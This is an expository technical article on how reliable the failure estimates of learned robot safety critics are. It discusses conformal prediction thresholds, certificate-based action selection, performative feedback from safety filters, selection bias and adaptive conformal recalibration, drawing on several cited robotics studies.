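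The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point-shaped agent and a car each had to avoid traps in a maze, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. With χ at 0.03 and four random seeds, the conservative critic had fewer failures during training than the alternatives, with similar or better task reward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reported a reduction of up to 50% relative to earlier safe-exploration methods. One alternative, whose safety critic used an ensemble of networks instead of the conservative term, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training.

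Failures still occurred when χ was 0. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to network error early in training, which their theory can't precisely account for. The main results cover failures and rewards but don't compare the estimates with measured failure rates. These results support the method as a way of learning with fewer accidents, but they don't show whether a state rated at 0.20 fails 15% of the time or 1%.

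### A threshold from 99 recorded failures

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the critic's numbers to mean anything. An engineer who wants an alarm to miss at most 5% of failures, and who has 99 failed runs that played no part in training, can proceed as follows:

1. For each failed run, find the critic's highest estimate up to one second before the failure, while a handover could still help. Subtract it from 1 to get the run's score, so that a high score means the critic rated a failing run as safe.
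2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.95, which gives 95, and take the 95th smallest score. Say it is 0.88.
4. In use, raise the alarm whenever 1 minus the estimate is 0.88 or less, meaning that the estimate is at least 0.12.

The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the next failed run is like the 99 recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. In 95 of those places, it is no higher than the 95th smallest recorded score, so the alarm sounds with a probability of 95%. Ties can only raise that probability. In general, with N recorded failures and a permitted miss rate ε, the engineer sets the threshold at the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

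There must be enough recorded failures for this position to exist. For a 5% miss rate with 19 failures, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the lowest estimate among them. The next failure has a one in 20 chance of getting a lower estimate than all of them. With 18 failures, that chance is one in 19, or 5.3%, so only an alarm that always sounds meets the requirement. A 1% miss rate takes at least 99 failures, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

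In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), Feldman, Vincent and colleagues found a way to avoid setting failures aside. A person watches runs and stops any that become unsafe, and an alarm sounds when the robot comes within a certain distance of a state where the person stopped an earlier run. They prove that the same recorded states can both define the dangerous region and set this distance. Their method is meant for cases with around 25 unsafe examples, where the lowest miss rate anyone can guarantee is one in 26, or 3.8%. In hardware tests with 30 quadcopter flights across six navigation tasks, they used such a region to make an existing controller safer.

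These sample sizes look too small to a statistician, and Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. If a fixed alarm catches all of 30 recorded failures, nobody can conclude with high confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, because an alarm that misses 5% would catch all 30 about 21% of the time. The conformal guarantee instead averages over the sets of failures that the engineer might have collected, as well as over the next failure.

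Any one threshold can therefore miss more than 5% of failures. If the scores are independent, a threshold from 19 failures has a true miss rate above 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 99 failures, the probability is still about 45%, although the true rate is then unlikely to be far above 5%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports experiments in which conformal failure detectors met the guaranteed bound on average, but many individual detectors, each built from a single dataset, did not. The paper favours PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold for the detector in use with a confidence that the designer chooses. For the simple threshold described here, a designer needs 59 recorded failures, with the threshold set at the lowest estimate among them, to be 95% confident of missing at most 5% of failures.

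### Why catching failures isn't calibration

A guarantee to catch 95% of failures concerns the probability of an alarm given a failure, whereas calibration concerns the probability of a failure given an estimate. The difference matters most when failures are rare, as with thresholds set on balanced samples. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, and the alarm catches 95% of the failures but also sounds in 10% of the safe runs, then only 95 of the 1,085 runs with alarms, or about 9%, are failures.

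| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Run is safe | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, precede a failure. An operator who took an alarm to mean a 95% chance of failure would overestimate that chance more than tenfold.

The procedure uses only the order of the critic's outputs, so halving every estimate would leave the alarms unchanged. The guarantee holds even for a critic that outputs random numbers, but that critic's alarm catches 95% of failures by sounding in about 95% of all runs. Luo and colleagues also found in their experiments that a worse score increased false alarms without increasing missed failures. The false-alarm rate stayed below 1% in many of their settings on a driver-warning system and a grasping robot.

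If better maintenance cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% without changing what failures look like, a calibrated critic's estimates could become too high, but an alarm based only on failure data still catches 95% of failures. However, the share of its alarms that precede a failure would drop from 9% to about 1%, so an operator may start to ignore them.

### Exchangeable runs

The rank argument requires the recorded failures and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions satisfy this assumption. Moving the robot to a building with different hazards or updating the policy breaks it. A filter that acts on the alarm can also break it by changing which failures occur.

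Luo and colleagues point out that exchangeability is weaker than independence. Moments from one drive are related to each other, but each can still be exchangeable with recorded moments from other drives. Every warning then has the stated chance of failing, but the failures may come in clusters. Clustering hardly matters to a driver who will face at most one collision, but it matters more to a company with thousands of cars, because one unusual snowstorm could make many warnings fail at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between missed warnings in two sets of real driving data.

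The guarantee also does not apply to each state separately. If 4% of a robot's falls happen on ramps, an alarm can miss every one of them and still catch 95% of falls overall. An engineer can set a separate threshold for ramps, using a variant called Mondrian conformal prediction, but then needs at least 19 recorded falls on ramps. The per-group bounds that Mao and colleagues attach to corrected estimates have a similar limit.

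### Verified reachability values

Conformal methods also apply to reachability values, whose sign is supposed to separate safe states from unsafe ones. In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025), Tayal, Singh and colleagues train a network to learn a value for each combination of a state and a budget for running costs. A value of zero or below should mean the machine can stay out of the failure set within that budget. Learning errors can give an unsafe state a value below zero, so Tayal and colleagues replace zero with a stricter limit, δ, such as −0.1.

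To choose δ, they draw random states that the network rates as safe and simulate the learned policy from each. The first candidate for δ is the lowest value among the states that fail, since every sampled state below it stayed safe. They then test limits between this candidate and zero to find one that rejects fewer safe states and still meets the required safety level. They use the binomial distribution to calculate a bound on the share of unsafe states from the number of failures in the sample.

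If three of 1,000 sampled states fail, for example, an exact binomial bound puts the unsafe share at no more than 0.8% with 95% confidence. The theorem as printed counts one failure too few, so a sample with no failures would certify any level of safety, however small the sample. The correct bound for 1,000 sampled states with no failures is 0.3%.

In three case studies, the method had a 100% safety rate and lower costs than the baselines. One baseline, a planner with a barrier function, also had a 100% safety rate.

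This guarantee has an explicit confidence level, which the plain conformal threshold lacks. But it still applies only to states drawn at random from the region that the network accepts. The 0.8% might all lie in a single narrow passage, and a robot that used that passage every day would fail far more often than 0.8% of the time. The test also relies on a known model of the machine's motion, so an error in the model affects the verification as well as the policy.

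### SAFECAST and conditions that change

Robots that follow written instructions rarely work under the same conditions as their calibration runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for vision-language-action policies. It builds on SAFE, an earlier detector in which a small network takes the policy's internal features at every step and outputs a score for the risk that the task will fail. SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over the run.

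SAFECAST adds contrast sets, which are runs under deliberately altered conditions, to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. The researchers place distracting objects in the scene or reword the instruction, then run the robot again and record whether it succeeds. They tested the detector under further changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over a range of threshold settings.

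| Setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Simulation, π0 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings. On the real arm with the π0 model, however, it did worse than an alarm that always sounds, partly because most test runs failed, which favors a constant alarm. But SAFECAST's score there was only 0.30 at a setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, so either it missed at least about 70% of failures or at least about 70% of its alarms were false.

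Rajaprakash and colleagues set their thresholds from the scores of successful runs, so the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed failures. Guaranteeing a miss rate would require ranking the scores of failed runs instead. Their data would allow that, because the π0 calibration set for the real arm has 49 failures but only 23 successes, 9 of them from contrast sets. With 23 successes, the lowest false-alarm rate that ranking can guarantee is one in 24, or about 4%.

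Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding altered runs also doesn't make the data exchangeable with whatever the robot meets later. Pooling a wider set of visual and language changes generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions. The gains are therefore evidence that this data helps under the changes they tested, but they don't guarantee that it will help under others.

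### Safety from a certificate

If the critic's estimates are hard to trust, a designer can try to make safety independent of them. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) do this for diffusion policies, which generate short sequences of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Their controller, CAST, draws eight candidate sequences from a trained policy and discards those that fail a safety check, called the certificate. It then executes the remaining sequence rated highest by a critic that predicts task success.

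The certificate compares predicted clearance with the largest errors the designer expects. Suppose the predicted distance between a robot's hand and a moving obstacle never falls below 9 cm. If the hand is always within 2 cm of its predicted position and the obstacle within 4 cm of its own, the real distance is at least 9 − 2 − 4 = 3 cm. This reasoning is the core of the proof. It doesn't depend on how the controller chose among the certified candidates, so a certified step is safe however wrong the critic is.

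In the experiments, a bad critic reduced performance but not safety, as long as the predictions were right. When Moroncelli and Roveda shuffled the critic's scores for a simulated quadrotor avoiding a no-fly zone, successful flights fell from 68% to 43%, but the quadrotor never entered the zone. For a simulated arm carrying a can past a moving cylinder, CAST completed the task without a violation in 89% of runs, compared with 61% for a filter that edits the policy's action.

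The proof requires accurate error margins rather than an accurate critic. Moroncelli and Roveda set the obstacle margin by conformal prediction, scoring each recorded episode by its largest forecast error. Scoring whole episodes matters because small chances of error add up over many steps. With margins designed to hold 99% of the time at each step, the obstacle left its margin at some point in more than half of the episodes. With margins calibrated over whole episodes for a 5% miss rate, the obstacle left its margin in 4.5% of CAST's episodes.

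The robot's own prediction error has no such guarantee, and the theorem adds the probability that this error exceeds the available clearance to the bound on violations. In the same test, this happened in 12% of episodes, so the bound is about 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17. No collision occurred in the 200 episodes, which suggests that the bound is loose, but the certificate alone doesn't establish a lower rate.

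Larger prediction errors caused serious failures. When a simulated wheeled robot's actuators were 30% weaker than the certificate assumed, CAST violated the constraint in up to 38% of episodes, compared with none when the model was exact. Another version, which also learned from past runs which actions would leave it with certified options later, violated it in at most 1.6%. Both versions used the same certificate, so safety again depended on a learned estimate once the certificate's model was wrong.

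The proof also covers only certified steps, and sometimes no candidate passes. With an obstacle 12 cm in radius, this happened often, and CAST violated the constraint in 32% of runs. In tests with a crossing pedestrian, no contact began during a certified action in any of 30,000 episodes, but some began while the robot was executing an uncertified fallback. Moroncelli and Roveda then replaced the fallback with a braking manoeuvre that the certificate had already checked. With margins calibrated over whole episodes, every remaining contact came after the robot had stopped, when a pedestrian can still walk into it.

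Another assumption is that the hazard ignores the robot. Real pedestrians step aside, hesitate or reach towards a machine, and forecasts calibrated on people who do none of these things may be wrong by more than the margin. All the tests were simulated, so they provide little evidence about prediction errors on hardware.

A certificate needs a formula for failure, such as a minimum distance or a limit on effort. Designers often use learned critics because they can't write such a formula, as with spilled liquid or the start of a fall. For those failures, a certificate can still limit speed or keep the robot away from people, but the controller can predict that a cup is about to tip only by using an estimate learned from outcomes.

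## What happens when the controller acts on the estimate

Once a controller acts on a critic's estimates, it changes the outcomes the critic learns from. Suppose a critic estimates that a walking robot has a 0.30 probability of falling on a sharp turn, and a filter hands every such turn to a slower backup policy. Over the next month the robot meets 1,000 of these turns and falls in 20 (2%), so the critic seems to have overstated the risk fifteenfold.

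The critic's estimate of 0.30 may have been correct. It is an estimate of the failure probability under the nominal policy, which pursues the task with no filter, and that policy didn't finish any of the 1,000 turns. The 2% is the failure rate of the backup policy from the same states. The month's data don't confirm the 0.30 either, because the handovers and the 20 falls would have been the same if the nominal risk had been 3% or 60%.

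*Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot arm that acts on such an estimate. The arm fits a wrench onto a nut, and a network forecasts whether the attempt will succeed. When success looks unlikely, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. The researchers trained the network on 10,000 simulated attempts without retries. On the real arm, 11 of 150 attempts failed without the forecaster and 2 of 150 failed with it. The forecasts would look too pessimistic compared with the second set of outcomes, because they predict how an attempt would end without a retry.

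The arm probably also interrupted some attempts that would have succeeded. With the middle-sized nut, it retried in 7 of 50 attempts, but only 4 of 50 had failed without the forecaster. These counts are small, and nobody can tell which retries were unnecessary.

### Outcomes that the filter hides

If a filter blocks a turn, nobody sees whether that turn would have ended in a fall. The same is true of an allowed turn if the backup takes over partway through. Suppose the robot starts a turn rated at 0.08 and begins to wobble, the estimate climbs to 0.40, and the backup takes over. The record shows a turn without a fall, but the nominal policy didn't finish it.

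Field data therefore correct the critic when it underestimates the probability of failure, but not when it overestimates it. Suppose the filter's threshold is 0.10. If the critic outputs 0.02 for a step that fails 20% of the time, the filter allows the step and the falls soon reveal the error. If the critic outputs 0.20 for a step that fails 2% of the time, the filter always blocks the step, so the robot never collects the data that would correct the estimate and could avoid low-risk ramps for years.

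Engineers have several ways to deal with the missing outcomes. The table applies them to the 1,000 sharp turns, assuming the nominal risk really is 30%.

| Method | Expected real falls | Risk that the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the filter on | 20 | Backup policy |
| Run the critic without letting it intervene | 300 | Nominal policy |
| Replay blocked turns in simulation | 20 | Nominal policy in the simulator |
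| Release 5% of blocked turns at random | 34 | Nominal policy |
| Reweight existing records | 20 | Nominal policy, for actions that a filter sometimes allowed |
| Train the critic for the filtered policy | 20 | Each action followed by the filtered policy |

Running the critic without letting it intervene is the most direct way to test its estimates, but it leads to 280 extra falls. That might be acceptable for a light robot on a padded floor. A person who stands by to catch the robot prevents us from seeing whether it would have fallen, just as a filter does.

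Replay causes no real falls, and the engineer can repeat each turn hundreds of times. But the robot's sensors record only part of the state, so the simulator may restart the turn without the film of water that made it dangerous. Any error in the simulator's physics also affects the result.

With random release, about 50 of the 1,000 turns go ahead, and about 15 of those end in a fall, compared with one if the backup had taken over. The measured fall rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a true risk of 3% or 60% but not 20%. The engineer can release turns more often when their estimated risk is just above the threshold, where each release adds little risk and the result is most useful for setting the threshold. To measure the nominal risk, the filter has to stay off after a release until the run ends or the deadline passes.

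If the filter released some kinds of turn more often than others, the engineer can correct for this by reweighting. A turn that had a 5% chance of release counts 20 times, and one that had a 50% chance counts twice. Records from an earlier, looser filter can also help, without causing new falls. Reweighting cannot make up for actions that every filter blocked, and, as in importance sampling, a very large weight can let one unusual run dominate the result.

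SQRL avoids part of the problem by training its critic to estimate failure probability under the filtered policy, so ordinary runs with the filter on supply the right outcomes for allowed actions. During pre-training, in an environment where failures are tolerable, Srinivasan and colleagues also look for actions with estimates just below the threshold, because those outcomes are the most useful for deciding where the boundary should lie. After pre-training, the robot provides outcomes above the threshold only when no candidate passes. It then takes the candidate with the lowest estimate, so these actions aren't typical of the ones the filter blocks.

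### Performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A model is performatively stable if it's still the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. They explain that a stable model's predictions are calibrated against the outcomes that follow from acting on them, rather than against past outcomes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which someone optimises a model and deploying it then shifts the data.

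A safety filter can prevent this process from settling on one estimate. Suppose the filter blocks sharp turns when their estimated failure probability is above 0.10, and an engineer resets the estimate each month to the previous month's failure rate. The estimate starts at 0.30, so the filter blocks the turns and 2% of attempts end in a fall. The next month the estimate is 0.02, so the filter allows the turns and 30% end in a fall, which returns the estimate to 0.30. No fixed estimate equals the failure rate it produces, because any estimate above 0.10 leads to a rate of 2% and any other estimate leads to 30%.

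If the engineer uses the average over all past months instead, the estimate settles near 0.10. The filter then allows the turns in about two months out of seven, and the long-run failure rate is 0.02 + (2/7) × 0.28 = 0.10, the same as the estimate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that any online learning method converges to performative stability, however deployment affects the data, if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.

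The estimate now matches the failure rate, but the robot falls five times as often as it would if the backup took every sharp turn. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) examines whether predictions that match the outcomes they help to shape are truly valuable, and in this example they aren't. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) discusses a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering them. The tension is clear in a safety filter, whose purpose is to prevent the falls that its critic predicts.

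The engineer can end the cycle by estimating two failure probabilities for each turn, 0.30 if the nominal policy continues and 0.02 if the backup takes over. Neither estimate depends on the threshold, but each real turn provides outcome data for only one of them. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes that such problems can take the form of a contextual bandit, in which a learner chooses one of several actions and sees only that action's outcome.

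### Choosing the lowest of several estimates

A controller's choice of actions can also make a calibrated critic misleading. Suppose half of a robot's states carry no risk of a fall and half carry a 20% risk, whatever the robot does. For each action independently, the critic outputs either 0.05 or 0.15. The probability that it outputs 0.05 is 3/4 in a safe state and 1/4 in a risky one.

This critic is perfectly calibrated. A quarter of the actions rated at 0.05 are taken in risky states, so 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of them end in a fall. Three quarters of those rated at 0.15 are taken in risky states, so 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of them end in a fall.

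Suppose the controller draws ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. In a safe state, at least one candidate is almost certain to get an estimate of 0.05. In a risky state, the probability of this is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.944. The chosen action therefore has an estimate of 0.05 in 97% of states. Among those states, the risky share is 0.944 / (1 + 0.944) = 0.486, so the failure rate is 0.486 × 0.20 = 9.7%.

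| Candidates | How often the lowest estimate is 0.05 | Failure rate when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 69% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 88% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 9.7% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 10.0% |

All the actions in a state share one true risk, so an estimate of 0.05 is 0.15 too low in any risky state and 0.05 too high in any safe one. Over all actions these errors cancel, because estimates of 0.05 are three times as common in safe states as in risky ones. The estimate becomes wrong when the controller picks the action with the lowest of ten estimates in each state. Nearly every state has an action rated at 0.05, so almost as many of the chosen actions come from risky states as from safe ones, and the errors no longer cancel.

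If each action had its own risk, independent of the others in the same state, a chosen action rated at 0.05 would fail 5% of the time, however many candidates there were. In real robots, the risk is partly shared by all actions in a state and partly specific to each one. For example, a slippery floor makes every step riskier, but a long step is still riskier than a short one.

The controller in this example ignores useful information in the other nine estimates. If only three of the ten candidates have an estimate of 0.05, the odds are 81 to 1 that the state is risky. An engineer could consider all ten estimates before deciding whether to hand over control. Alternatively, the engineer could recalibrate using only the actions the controller executes, which would change 0.05 to 0.097. That correction would be valid only for this selection rule with ten candidates.

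### EigenSafe's robot-arm trial

Jang and colleagues tested selection of this kind on the real arm in their almond-pouring task. At each step, a policy trained to imitate all the human demonstrations, including the failed ones, proposes 50 actions, some of which may copy mistakes. The EigenSafe critic scores each action for safety, and the arm executes the action at a chosen safety rank.

Jang and colleagues ranked candidate actions by score and ran 20 trials at each rank they tested. Higher-scored actions generally gave better safety and task success, but the tenth-ranked action gave the best results overall, better than both the top-scored action and a policy trained only on successful demonstrations. The researchers recommend choosing the action whose rank is about one fifth of the number of candidates.

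They attribute the poor results of the top-scored action to the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. The critic learned from the demonstrations, so it must extrapolate to score an action unlike any of them. Suppose each proposal has an independent 2% chance of being a strange movement that the critic wrongly scores above all normal ones. At least one strange movement will appear among 50 proposals 64% of the time, and whenever that happens, a controller that picks the top-scored action will execute a strange one. The tenth-ranked action is strange only if ten or more proposals are, which happens less than once in a million steps.

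This explanation fits better than the selection effect alone. In the example with safe and risky states, choosing the lowest estimate makes the critic overconfident, but the robot falls no more often than if it chose at random. The top-scored action can be worse than the tenth only if the critic's largest underestimates of risk are for actions that are more dangerous.

The score also estimates what would happen if the demonstrators' behaviour continued, but in the trial the arm uses the score to choose again at every step, so it follows a different policy.

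With 20 trials per setting, the ranking of the settings is uncertain. For example, if one setting were safe in 18 of 20 trials and another in 14, the exact 95% intervals would be 68% to 99% and 46% to 88%. Two settings with the same true safety rate of 80% would differ by four or more safe trials in about 16% of such comparisons. The recommended rank was chosen using the same trials in which it did best, so luck may have contributed to its lead. New trials comparing only the first and tenth ranks would be a stronger test.

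### How accepted risks add up

A filter makes a new decision at every step, and each one may accept a small risk. These risks add up unless the estimate already covers the whole remaining run under the policy that will finish it. For example, if a filter allows any action with at most a 1% chance of a fall in the next second, a robot that always runs at that limit has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45% chance of falling within a minute.

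To keep the risk for the minute at 10%, the limit would have to be about 0.18% per second. The engineer would need about 1,700 one-second tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that limit.

A discounted estimate can hide the same accumulation. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step and the discount factor is 0.99. The correct discounted probability of a fall is 0.09, so a filter with a threshold of 0.10 allows every step. Over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 commands a second, the robot falls in 63% of runs. SQRL's proof limits only the discounted probability, so this robot would satisfy the proof's bound.

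The risk of failure accumulates over repeated tasks in the same way. If each round succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of successes before the first failure is p / (1 − p). For the smallest nut, Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 92% without the forecaster and 96% with it, which give average streaks of 11.5 and 24 rounds. The chance of completing 20 rounds in a row rises from 19% to 44%. They report that streaks on the real arm matched these averages well, although they ran only three trials for each nut size.

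### Changing conditions and online recalibration

Even a critic calibrated for the filtered policy can become miscalibrated when a foot wears down or the robot moves to a building with more wet floors. The filter can also lead the robot into states that were rare in the training data, such as the awkward postures in which a backup policy returns control.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* measured how much unfamiliar images affect a network that labels a vehicle's situation as safe or unsafe. The images came from a model that predicts future camera views, and the model's errors had distorted them. For the simulated racing car, the network wrongly labelled 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images and 53% on distorted ones. For the physical Donkey Car, the figure rose from 3% to 18%.

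The researchers then adapted the network during use, without new labels. They made several altered versions of each image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusted the network to give a confident, consistent answer across them. This reduced the error on distorted images to 7% for the racing car and 9% for the Donkey Car. But training a network to be confident pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, which can make its calibration worse. The researchers compared the adapted network's labels with the true outcomes, but didn't do the same for its probabilities.

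Online recalibration uses recent outcomes, for example by refitting the correction map each week. It responds slowly when failures are rare. If the failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures in 300 runs rises from three to six, but six or more would happen about 8% of the time even at the old rate. Waiting for more runs makes the change easier to detect, but the robot keeps using the wrong estimates in the meantime.

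Adaptive conformal inference reacts after every prediction. It counts an error larger than the conformal bound as a miss, and after each step it changes the miss rate that the bound aims for:

new rate = old rate + λ · (α − e)

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and λ at 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens the bound. Each step without a miss raises the rate by 0.0005, so 19 such steps offset one miss.

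Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = α + (first rate − last rate) / (λ · T)

The working rate can't drift far below 0, where the bound is so wide that no miss is possible, or far above 1, where every step counts as a miss. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows, even if conditions change and the data aren't exchangeable. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.05, the average miss rate can't exceed 11% after 100 steps or 5.6% after 1,000.

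*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses this rule to adjust the threshold of a learned reachability filter. After each step, the method compares the critic's value for the action with a one-step target calculated from the next observation. If recent values have been too high, the filter requires a larger safety margin before it lets the task policy act. The paper reports fewer safety violations in two simulated driving tasks than with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

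Huriot and colleagues' guarantee concerns the critic's values rather than observed failures. If the critic rates a car as safe until it reaches a wall, its successive values agree and the threshold doesn't change until the learned failure detector reacts, which may be too late. The guarantee also averages over all steps, including those under the backup policy. If the target is 5% and the task policy controls 100 of 1,000 steps, all 50 permitted errors could occur in those 100. They describe the result as a soft guarantee and don't claim that the backup is safe.

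What counts as a miss matters because the standard rule steers the miss rate towards its target, not just below it. If a miss meant a fall and the target was 10%, the rule would keep relaxing the filter until 10% of sharp turns ended in a fall, the same outcome as when the engineer averaged past months. It makes more sense to count prediction errors that may do no harm, such as misjudging a distance by more than the bound.

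In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) count errors of this kind. They predict a safety margin that the robot can measure after each step, so every executed action supplies an outcome. They note that the standard rule adjusts by the same amount after a near miss and a disaster. Their version multiplies e by 1 + β · c, where c is the severity of any violation, from 0 to 1, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. With β at 4 and the earlier settings, the worst violation lowers the working rate by 0.0495, about five times as much as a harmless error. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard rule in all their experiments.

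Another approach is to test the robot and its filter together before deployment, so that the measured failure rate includes the filter's interventions. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) does this for a simulated vehicle that must infer what a pedestrian will do. The paper uses conformal prediction to verify the filter only where that inference is likely to be reliable. The resulting filter rejected fewer actions than one verified over all situations, but its guarantee doesn't cover cases in which the vehicle misjudges what the pedestrian will do.

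Online adaptation doesn't always beat a well-chosen fixed margin. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) compared the two in simulated adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps its distance from the one ahead, and found that some fixed margins remained competitive. In one comparison, a robust filter kept more episodes safe than the adaptive one, although the adaptive filter used less computing time on average.
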